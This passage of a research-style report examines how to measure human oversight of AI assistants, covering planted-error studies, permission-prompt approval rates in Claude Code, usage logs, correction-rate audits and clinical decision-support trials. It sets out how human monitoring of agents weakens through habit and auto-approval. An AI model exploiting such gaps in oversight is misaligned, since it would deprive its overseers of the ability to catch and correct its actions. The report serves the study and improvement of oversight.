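where p is the chance that a check would reveal a mistake, L is what that mistake would cost the person deciding whether to check, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 5% of claims, a mistake costs the insurer £400 on average, and a reliable check takes ten minutes of a handler's time, worth £5. Checking saves an average of 0.05 × £400 = £20 per claim, so the insurer would want handlers to check all of them. But a handler with a daily quota loses the ten minutes herself and bears little of the £400.

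Trust affects p, because someone who thinks the assistant is almost always right expects a check to find nothing. Convenience affects c. To separate the two, the insurer could place the relevant policy clause and repair invoice beside the recommendation for a random half of its handlers, then compare how many wrong recommendations each half accepts. With the documents in front of them, handlers who had skipped checks because of the effort should catch more mistakes, while those who were sure the assistant was right would still have no reason to look.

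Making checking easier doesn't always help people find more mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that showed a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. If the insurer's new screen has no effect, the screen may be poorly designed, and the effort of checking may still have been what held handlers back.

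Time pressure also makes it harder to check a recommendation. Nguyen and colleagues cite research suggesting that people with a heavier workload may accept a machine's suggestions more often without trusting it more. The insurer could lower the daily quota for some handlers and see whether they reject more wrong recommendations.

Raising the stakes changes L. For a random sample of claims, an on-screen notice could tell handlers that a senior colleague will review their decision. If handlers catch more wrong recommendations on those claims, they could have found the errors all along but hadn't thought it worth the effort. Trust ratings may also be more informative in these cases. Chancey and Handley argue that trust can explain behaviour only when people have a real choice and face some risk. In their experiment, components of trust helped explain participants' responses only in the high-risk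 group.

For all these tests, recording whether users check answers is better than asking them. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's answers and 51% said they do so selectively. They may well believe this, but people are bad at reporting their own habits. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded whether participants opened the links supplied with an answer or searched the internet themselves, and a company can log the same actions in its own product.

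### Habit, and what past behaviour predicts

People can keep responding to a machine after they have had plenty of opportunity to learn that it doesn't help. In Meyer's (2001) *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students sorted items in a simulated production task that included a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but those who got uninformative warnings kept responding to them throughout the experiment.

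A habit usually depends on a familiar cue. The insurer could move the buttons or reword the prompt for some handlers without giving them any new information. If those handlers then catch more of the assistant's mistakes, they had probably been responding to the familiar screen. The insurer would need to measure this soon after the change, before the new version becomes familiar.

Because habits persist, a person's early behaviour can predict their later behaviour better than a questionnaire can. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed three experiments in which a robot advised people on whether they needed protective gear before entering a series of buildings. Participants had filled in a twelve-item questionnaire on their disposition to trust, with statements such as "Most people are honest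 in their dealings with others".

The inventory didn't predict whether people followed the robot's first recommendation in any of the experiments. It didn't predict their later choices in two experiments, and in the third, people who scored one point higher followed the robot about 5 percentage points less. Early behaviour was a better predictor in that third experiment. People who followed the first recommendation later followed about 12 percentage points more of the remaining ones than people who didn't, and those who followed the robot straight after its first mistake later followed it about 19 percentage points more often. Results were less consistent in the second experiment, where the first choice predicted later ones but behaviour over the whole first mission didn't.

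The inventory was at a disadvantage because it was written for online shopping and asks about people in general. Trust in a particular assistant should predict more. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who scored higher on trust followed the AI's advice more often and made less use of the underlying evidence, although the second association was small. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people judged the carbohydrates in meals with an AI's help. Those who reported more trust were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions about the source of the carbohydrates, but trust was not significantly associated with following the AI on the overall decision.

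Past compliance therefore helps a company predict how often people will accept recommendations while the screen, the quota and the rules stay the same. It is little help in predicting what they will do when these change, because people who accept out of habit, to avoid a fine or from sound judgement can all leave the same record. Trust ratings might be more useful then, for example to predict which handlers will keep consulting the assistant after the insurer lifts its requirement. None of these studies tested that, but the insurer could test it by collecting anonymous ratings, linked to usage by a code, before it lifts the rule.

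### Planted errors

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, asks for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an Anthropic announcement from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the assistant presents for approval.

Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. That may be true, but most commands are probably safe, as the company acknowledges, so an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. Users also have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, because a safe plan may still not be what they wanted. To find out whether people read the prompts, researchers have to show them one they should refuse.

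A planted error is a known mistake that researchers harmlessly put in front of users to see whether they catch it. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught it. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

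Anthropic was arguing for replacing most of these prompts with an automated check by default, so a low figure supported its case. The testers also had less to lose than they would have had in their own projects, because they were working in an environment built for the study. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. The sample is large enough that the margin of error is only about 2 points, so the main uncertainty is how well the result applies to programmers doing their own work.

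The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habit, but growing trust could also explain it, since someone who has seen 50 safe commands has some reason to expect another. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position. If the position wasn't random, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. A follow-up study could randomize the position and give half the testers a short break just before the dangerous prompt. A break doesn't make the assistant less reliable, so if those testers caught more dangerous commands, habit or fatigue would be the better explanation.

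Someone who misses an error may still have looked for it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes delivered work with a hidden defect. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. To separate inattention from lack of skill, researchers can tell a second group that the work contains an error. If 60% of warned handlers find a misquoted policy clause and 20% of unwarned handlers do, the 40-point difference reflects how hard people looked. The 40% who miss it despite the warning need better tools or training.

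Researchers also need to count false alarms, because a person who objects to everything will catch every planted error. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a study in which experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors that were 2 points off and 55% of those that were 4 points off, so a study with only large errors would have made them look more careful. They changed their own ratings in 21% of the cases with planted errors and 17% of the others, which suggests that they often noticed a problem without acting on it.

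The choice of errors matters in other ways too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. No system caught seven of the errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information. People may also struggle to notice missing information, such as when a draft letter doesn't mention the right to appeal. Litvak also notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. The insurer can reduce this problem by planting mistakes its assistant has actually made, in roughly the same proportions.

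### How many people a test needs

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether a redesigned screen raises the share of handlers who catch a planted error from 20% to 30%. For each group, it needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists (5% significance), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding one that does (80% power). Here, n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290 handlers per group, each of whom sees one planted error. To tell 20% from 40%, about 80 per group would be enough, while telling 20% from 25% would take about 1,090.

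Few companies have 580 people doing the same job. Showing each person several errors reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because careful handlers tend to catch most of the errors and careless ones very few. If the results for two errors seen by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, five errors provide as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.2) ≈ 2.8 independent ones. The insurer would then need about 105 handlers per group, rather than the 58 it would need if the results were independent.

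### Vigilance, consent and debriefing

The main scientific objection is that planted errors may change the vigilance they are supposed to measure. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people detected more failures when automation was less reliable. If the insurer's assistant is wrong on 4% of claims and the insurer plants errors in another 4%, handlers face twice as many errors as usual. This may make them more watchful, and the insurer would then overestimate how many mistakes they normally catch.

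The insurer can limit this effect by planting very few errors and analysing only the first one each handler sees. It can also check for it by leaving some handlers without planted errors and having experts re-decide a sample of claims from both groups. If the two groups let through similar shares of the assistant's own mistakes, the planted errors probably did little to change handlers' vigilance. Some employers might welcome the extra vigilance and plant errors permanently as training, but their catch rate would then describe people who expect to be tested.

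Planting errors also deceives handlers, so the insurer should tell them beforehand that test cases may appear, though not necessarily when or what kind. A general notice months in advance probably affects vigilance less than one on the day. The insurer must remove each planted error before a payment or letter goes out, whether or not the handler caught it. Managers shouldn't see individual results, because handlers who fear punishment will learn to spot test cases instead of mistakes and will warn one another.

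Afterwards, researchers should debrief participants by showing them the planted error, explaining its purpose and letting them withdraw their data. Anthropic's account of its study doesn't mention a debriefing. Without one, a handler who catches a planted error will blame the assistant for a mistake it never made, and the study will have damaged the trust it was meant to measure. Handlers talk to each other, so the insurer should keep the study short and debrief everyone at the end. If a planted error could hurt someone before the researchers remove it, as with a drug dose on a hospital ward, the researchers should use old cases or a simulator, even though people may behave differently in those settings.

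## Reading usage logs and correction rates

The insurer might run a planted-error study once a year, but its software records what handlers do every day. These logs cover every user, are easy to collect and don't interrupt anyone's work. They record what people did but not why, so each signal has at least two plausible interpretations.

| Signal | One reading | Another reading | What would help decide |
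|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The output was good | The user didn't read it | Expert checks of accepted outputs |
| Edits before use | The user fixed mistakes | The user changed the style or added private knowledge | A sample of edits, sorted by type |
| Undo | The output was wrong | The user was trying out options | What the user did next |
| Override | The user spotted bad advice | The user dismisses all advice | Override rates for right and wrong advice |
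| Repeated or rephrased requests | The first answer failed | The user is developing an idea | Whether the new request has the same goal |
| Opened sources | The user is checking the answer | The user wants to read more about the topic | Whether people who open sources catch more errors |
| Auto-approval | The user trusts the assistant | The user is tired of being asked | Dangerous actions caught, and the risk of the task |
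| Interruption | The user spotted a mistake | The assistant was slow, or the user changed their mind | What the user typed next |
| Return visits | The assistant is useful | The user has no alternative, or the first visit failed | Results of the work, and use when alternatives exist |

The log already contains some of the data needed to interpret usage and correction rates, such as what the user typed after an interruption. Often, though, someone has to judge whether the assistant's output was right.

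Logs can also be incomplete. The charts in GitHub's usage dashboard for Copilot, its coding assistant, leave out use from the command line, so a programmer who moved to the command line would seem to have lost interest.

### Code that programmers accept and keep

LeadDev's *The rise* (2025) questioned whether acceptance rate, by then the default measure of coding assistants, was fit for purpose. Programmers at the company ZoomInfo accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions, according to *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025). Some of the other suggestions may have been correct, because a programmer who already knows what to type may keep typing.

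Accepting a suggestion takes one keystroke, and the programmer can change the code afterwards, as *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) points out. The acceptance rate also counts a single closing bracket the same as a twenty-line function. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally tuned Copilot for acceptance, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and keep.

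Counting what users keep is an improvement, but it has the same ambiguity. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Of the code AI agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in a commit (a saved version of the project). The share was 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, and 55.9% where people and agents both contributed. The researchers warn that the higher share may reflect better code or less scrutiny.

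They also ran a security scanner on the code before and after each commit, which helps to decide between these readings. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for commits that people and agents wrote together. Users kept more of the agent's code even though it had about three times as many detectable flaws per line, so better code is unlikely to be the main explanation. The comparison isn't conclusive, because people may vibe-code different kinds of project and a scanner detects only some flaws.

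In the same dataset, users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they waited for it to finish and then corrected it, rejected the work or reported a failure. A team that counted only interruptions would miss about nine in ten objections.

### Alerts that doctors override

Hospital software warns doctors about risky prescriptions, and hospitals have for years logged whether doctors accept or reject the advice. Many of these warnings come from fixed rules rather than AI, but interpreting the logs poses the same problem. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug allergy alerts from one hospital in Alabama. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

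The alerts may have been poor. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and in 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before. But the doctors may also have dismissed alerts by reflex. Masud and colleagues consider both explanations.

Splitting the log by a fact that should affect the decision can help show whether users are responding by reflex. A warning matters less if the patient has already taken the drug safely, so attentive doctors should override it more often. The doctors in this log overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. Even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, they overrode 98.5%. They may have had other good reasons to proceed, but rates this similar suggest they weren't weighing each alert.

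The same split gives a very different result in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, which covered 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 40% of alerts for patients with a previous prescription for this type of painkiller, and the published totals imply that they accepted 96% for everyone else. They seem to have taken the patient's history into account, although differences between departments may explain part of the gap. The insurer could run a similar test on its own log without knowing the right answer to any claim, for example by checking whether handlers override the assistant more often on unusual claims than on routine ones.

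Overall rates also depend on who receives the advice. Acceptance of the painkiller alerts ranged from 96% in emergency care to 43% in rheumatology. Sending more of the alerts to rheumatologists would lower the hospital's overall acceptance rate even if no doctor changed their behaviour.

The way a system delivers advice also affects how often users accept it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 0.99%. The three levels covered different kinds of problem, so design alone doesn't explain the differences. Even a 97% acceptance rate is weak evidence of trust if users can hardly refuse the advice.

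A high override rate can hide real influence. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined alerts that recommended treatment for kidney patients with high blood pressure. From the log alone, the alerts would look like a failure, because doctors overrode 59.6% of them, postponed another 14.6%, and signed only about a third of the recommended orders they placed from the alerts.

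But the alerts were part of a randomised trial, and doctors who saw them took the recommended action for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% for doctors who didn't see them. Some doctors apparently dismissed the alert and then ordered the treatment in their usual way. Samal and colleagues also found four cases in which a doctor seems to have ordered a drug through the alert by mistake, so even an acceptance isn't always deliberate.

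Many systems ask users why they rejected the advice, but the answers aren't reliable either. Doctors told Masud and colleagues that they often pick a meaningless reason, such as the default, to close the window. Some overrides have nothing to do with the quality of the advice. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes alerts that appeared by accident or before the doctor could act on them. The records also contain errors. In *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, a manual check of 65 logged overrides found that 88% matched the patients' charts.

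### Drafts that doctors edit

Edits give more detail than a yes-or-no decision, but they aren't a count of mistakes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) followed 31 doctors who used an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. Across the 960 notes with editing data, doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched.

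The doctors also checked 356 drafts for errors and judged that 5.3% contained at least one that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Ear, nose and throat specialists edited the most, changing a median of 34.4% of the words, yet they found no errors in the 26 drafts they reviewed. That sample is small, and the doctors reviewed their own notes, so they may have missed errors, but the heavy editing probably had more to do with the specialty than with mistakes. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians correct errors and restore missing details, but also rewrite text to follow their specialty's conventions, meet billing requirements and guard against lawsuits.

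The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. Removing "not" from "not allergic to penicillin" deletes one word but reverses the meaning. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* objects to similarity scores for whole notes because they don't show what content changed. So a company that wants to use edits as evidence of errors has to read some of them.

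### What a correction rate consists of

The correction rate is the share of the assistant's outputs that users edit, reject or reverse. It depends on three quantities:

correction rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the share of those errors that users catch (the detection rate), and f is the share of correct outputs that users change (the false-correction rate).

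Suppose the assistant produces 10,000 outputs, of which 10% are wrong. If users catch 60% of the errors and wrongly "correct" 1% of the good outputs, they make 600 + 90 = 690 corrections, a rate of 6.9%, and miss 400 errors.

Some months later, the correction rate has fallen to 3.95%. The assistant may have improved, or its users may have become less careful:

| | Before | Half as many errors | Less careful users |
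|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% | 30.5% |
| Errors caught | 600 | 300 | 305 |
| Good outputs "corrected" | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| All corrections | 690 | 395 | 395 |
| Correction rate | 6.9% | 3.95% | 3.95% |
| Escaped errors | 400 | 200 | 695 |

The log records 395 corrections in both cases, but escaped errors have halved in one and risen by almost three quarters in the other. A mixture of the two changes could produce the same correction rate with any number of escaped errors in between.

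A rising correction rate is just as ambiguous. If users started catching 80% of the original errors, the rate would rise from 6.9% to 8.9%, while the number of errors they missed would fall from 400 to 200. A manager whose target was fewer corrections would see this as a setback.

The correction rate also becomes less informative as the assistant gets better. If only 1% of outputs were wrong, users with the original habits would catch 60 errors and change 99 good outputs. Most corrections would then be unnecessary, and the rate would mainly reflect users' tastes and misunderstandings.

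Users' detection rate varies by type of error, because some errors are easier to spot than others. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes, finds that omissions may be especially hard to notice. In Taylor and colleagues' study, omissions were also the most common type of error, affecting 18% of drafts. If a new model makes fewer false statements but leaves out more, users may correct it less often even though its overall error rate hasn't changed and they read just as carefully.

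### Auditing a random sample

To find out why the correction rate fell, the company needs experts to check a random sample of outputs. They should assess the assistant's original output, not the user's final version, without knowing whether the user changed it.

The sample has to include outputs that users left alone, even though there are more of them to check. The corrected outputs alone wouldn't show whether the assistant had improved or users had become less careful, because experts would find that 76% of the corrections fixed a real error in the first case and 77% in the second. Of the 9,605 outputs that users left alone, about 2.1% would be wrong in the first case and 7.2% in the second.

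Corrected outputs are rare, so a simple random sample would contain very few of them. The company can sample each group separately and then scale the results up. Suppose experts check 200 of the 395 corrected outputs and 800 of the 9,605 untouched ones:

| | Half as many errors | Less careful users |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong among 200 corrected outputs | 152 | 154 |
| Wrong among 800 untouched outputs | 17 | 58 |
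| Estimated errors caught | 300 | 304 |
| Estimated escaped errors | 204 | 696 |
| Estimated detection rate | 60% | 30% |

For the less careful users, for example, the estimated number of escaped errors is 58 / 800 × 9,605 ≈ 696. The margin of error is about 100 for the estimate of 204 and about 170 for the estimate of 696, so the audit would clearly separate the two explanations. If each check takes ten minutes, as in the insurer's case, the experts need about 167 hours, which is far less than they would need to check all 10,000.

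Even rare mistakes by the experts can distort the estimate. Suppose the assistant has improved, so only 200 of the untouched outputs are wrong and 9,405 are right. If the experts mistakenly reject 2% of the right ones, they would add about 188 to the error count and nearly double the estimate. So a second expert should review every output that the first marks as wrong, along with some that the first passed.

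*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) includes a partial audit of this kind. AI reviewers had suggested 88,011 code changes, and the researchers examined a random sample of 383 that programmers hadn't adopted, to find out why. A sample of that size gives percentages with a margin of error of about 5 points. However, it included only suggestions that somebody had replied to, so it left out those that people ignored. The researchers would also need a similar sample of adopted suggestions to estimate how many of those were bad.

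A company that has recently run a planted-error study can also estimate the error rate by rearranging the equation:

e = (correction rate − f) / (d − f)

With a correction rate of 3.95% and a false-correction rate of 1%, a detection rate of 60% implies that 5% of outputs are wrong, while a detection rate of 30.5% implies that 10% are. Using planted errors to estimate the detection rate requires far fewer expert checks, but it works only if they are about as hard to spot as the assistant's real errors.

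### More auto-approval, more interruptions

The most detailed public study of how oversight changes as people gain experience is about the agent Claude Code. Users can answer its permission prompts or let it approve its own actions for a whole session. They can also interrupt it while it works.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience, all of whom had signed up after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

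Anthropic concludes that experienced users let the agent work, monitor it and step in when necessary, instead of approving each step. The rise in interruptions is the best evidence for this, because people who had simply stopped paying attention should interrupt less. Experienced users may not lose much protection by skipping approvals, since users approve the vast majority of permission prompts.

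However, the rise in auto-approval could itself cause some of the rise in interruptions. A user who approves each step can object by refusing permission, while a user with auto-approval can stop the agent only by interrupting it. Suppose that both kinds of session have the same number of turns, and that all users, new or experienced, interrupt 1% of turns in ordinary sessions and 21% in auto-approved ones. Increasing the share of auto-approved sessions from 20% to 40% would then raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9% without anyone becoming more watchful. A gap that large may be unrealistic, but a smaller one could still account for part of the rise. Publishing separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would show how much of the rise comes from the shift to auto-approval.

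Selection is another possible explanation. The study appeared in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day since signing up. The figures for 750 sessions therefore come from only the most intensive users, while nearly all users contribute to the figures for beginners. If intensive users prefer auto-approval and interrupt often from the start, both rates would rise with experience even if no individual changed. Anthropic could check this by comparing the early and late sessions of the same people.

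Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The mix of tasks was changing at the time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the share devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. Because new users start with manual approval, some of the increase in auto-approval may just reflect people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start.

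Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, users stopped Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

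Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both this drop and the rise in customer interruptions as good news. Both may be healthy, but Anthropic reported a measure of results only for its staff.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. But in Baumann and colleagues' data, it asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Their participants were open-source programmers who had chosen to publish their sessions, and most of their data is more recent than Anthropic's, so the difference may come from the users, the product or the way each team counted.

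Anthropic's reading is plausible. The figures show that experienced users still intervene, which suggests they haven't stopped supervising altogether when they use auto-approval. But the figures don't show that monitoring catches as many errors as approving each step. To test that, Anthropic could plant the same harmless but dangerous-looking command in auto-approved and step-by-step sessions, or have experts audit the finished work from both.

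### Privacy and automatic labels

Anthropic's privacy rules prevent it from checking its findings by reading the conversations. Instead, Claude reads them and answers fixed questions about each one, such as why the user interrupted. Analysts see only the combined results. The rules protect what people tell assistants about their illnesses, debts and employers, but make mistakes in Claude's answers hard to find.

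In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations with this method and found that the results were sensitive to how researchers worded their questions. The groups could test their wording on a public collection of chats, but people in that collection used AI more casually, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the company withheld all results for one question because it suspected the wording had distorted them.

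The appendix also warns against forcing the model to choose. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a problem even where there was none, and may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". Researchers can reduce this by allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". Anthropic had tested the accuracy of labels for a conversation's topic, but not of labels for the model's behaviour or the user's emotions. A chart of how many users seem frustrated or trusting would therefore have an unknown error rate.

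Even a fairly accurate labelling model can give a badly wrong total. Suppose users object to the assistant's answer in 5% of conversations. The model correctly flags 90% of these, but also wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations. It will flag 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 5% = 9.25% of all conversations, almost twice the true figure. To correct the total, people have to label a random sample by hand and measure how often the model misses an objection and how often it flags one that isn't there. Baumann and colleagues could compare their labelling models with human labels because their sessions were public.

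Privacy protections also limit what researchers can learn from the data. Because Anthropic drops any category with too few conversations or accounts, a rare but serious failure may never appear. The pilot excluded business customers, and each study drew its own sample, so researchers can't follow the same people from one study to the next. Public logs avoid these problems, but they include only people willing to be watched.

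The insurer has an easier task because its handlers work on company files, which its experts can read. As with planted errors, it should tell handlers what it records and keep individual results from their managers. If it uses a language model to label the rest of the log, it should keep the same model and questions throughout. If it has to change either, it should relabel some older records with the new model or questions, so that it can tell a change in the labeller from a change in the handlers.

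## Measuring the errors that reach the outcome

Downstream error is the rate of mistakes in the finished work or decision, weighted by how much harm each one does. It includes mistakes that users make on their own, because a customer whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim loses the same amount whether the assistant or the user made the mistake.

Like accuracy, the rate means little without a comparison group. Getting 190 of 1,000 claims wrong with the assistant is a good result if similar handlers working alone get 300 wrong, and a bad one if they get 150 wrong. Auditing the assistant's outputs, as a company might do to interpret its correction rate, doesn't provide this comparison, because an audit finds the errors that users let through but not the errors they would have made on their own.

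### Errors removed and errors added

An assistant can remove some errors and add others, and the total hides both. To separate them, the insurer can also run the assistant on the comparison group's claims without showing those handlers the recommendations. It can then compare the two groups on the claims where the assistant was right, and again on the claims where it was wrong. With the plain version of the assistant and 1,000 similar claims in each group, the insurer would find:

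| | Claims | Errors without the assistant | Errors with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 800 | 240 | 60 | −180 |
| Assistant wrong | 200 | 60 | 130 | +70 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 190 | −110 |

These are the same 180 corrections and 70 misled decisions that the insurer found by asking handlers for a first decision, but this time handlers didn't have to record one.

Harm can rise even when the number of errors falls. Suppose each error the assistant removed was an overpayment of £300, and each one it added was a wrongful refusal that cost a customer £1,500. The assistant prevented 180 × £300 = £54,000 of harm and caused 70 × £1,500 = £105,000, so harm rose by £51,000 even though errors fell by more than a third. These weights are partly a matter of judgement, because overpayments hurt the insurer and refusals hurt its customers. The insurer should choose the weights before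 it sees the results, and report the unweighted counts too so that anyone who disagrees can apply different weights.

### Setting up the comparison

The insurer has to decide what counts as an error. It could ask experts to decide each claim again, or count successful appeals. Counting appeals is cheaper, but some customers don't know they can appeal, and hardly anyone complains about an overpayment.

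It also has to set how long to wait before checking the outcome, and use the same delay for both groups. If appeals take up to three months to arrive, claims settled last week will appear to have almost no errors.

The experts who grade the claims shouldn't know which handlers had the assistant. Removing names may not be enough, because letters drafted with an assistant can be longer or share the same phrases. The insurer can reduce this problem by giving graders only the facts of the claim and the final decision.

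It is usually better to randomly assign the assistant to handlers than to individual claims, because a handler who uses it on Monday may apply what she learned to Tuesday's claims. The drawback is that results from the same handler are correlated, as are one person's responses to several planted errors. If ten handlers settle 100 claims each, a correlation of just 0.05 between results from the same handler means the 1,000 claims provide only as much information as about 170 independent ones.

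### An AI safety net in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, is built on GPT-4o. It checks clinicians' notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red warning but can still ignore the advice.

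*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Physicians who didn't know about the tool or the study graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%.

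OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and employs several of the researchers. Blind grading offers some protection against bias, but the physicians who graded the care saw only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement may be better record-keeping. The graders also agreed with each other only modestly more often than expected by chance.

The measured improvement was larger when language models graded the visits. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, treatment errors fell by 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had already checked the notes during the visit. A model's grades therefore need checking against human grades, as do its labels for usage logs.

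The 13% also includes the effect of coaching. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made only 4% fewer treatment errors, which could easily be chance. Penda then started coaching them and told each one how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The main results, including the 13%, come from the weeks after that.

Penda also ran the tool silently for the comparison group, whose clinicians never saw its warnings. By the end of the study, 20% of visits in the group with the tool ended with an unresolved red warning, compared with 40% in the comparison group. This method raises an ethical problem, because the hidden warnings might have prevented the lapse in three of the comparison group's five patient safety reports. One of those three patients died. A study that hides warnings needs a rule for when to step in and someone to watch for dangerous cases.

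Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Among those given an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% did so, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. A clinic that judged its tool by how few patients went elsewhere might therefore reward bad prescriptions.

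### Better decisions without healthier patients

A later trial at Penda measured patient outcomes more directly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group.

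After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the comparison group's.

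Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better, as in the earlier study. Both results can be right, because many patients in primary care recover even after a poor decision. Better decisions therefore prevent few failures, and a trial needs a great many patients to detect them. By the formula used for planted errors, detecting a fall in graded treatment errors from 57% to 49% takes about 600 visits per group. Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.6% takes about 17,300 patients per group, before allowing for patients who share a clinician. The trial had about 4,700 per group. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

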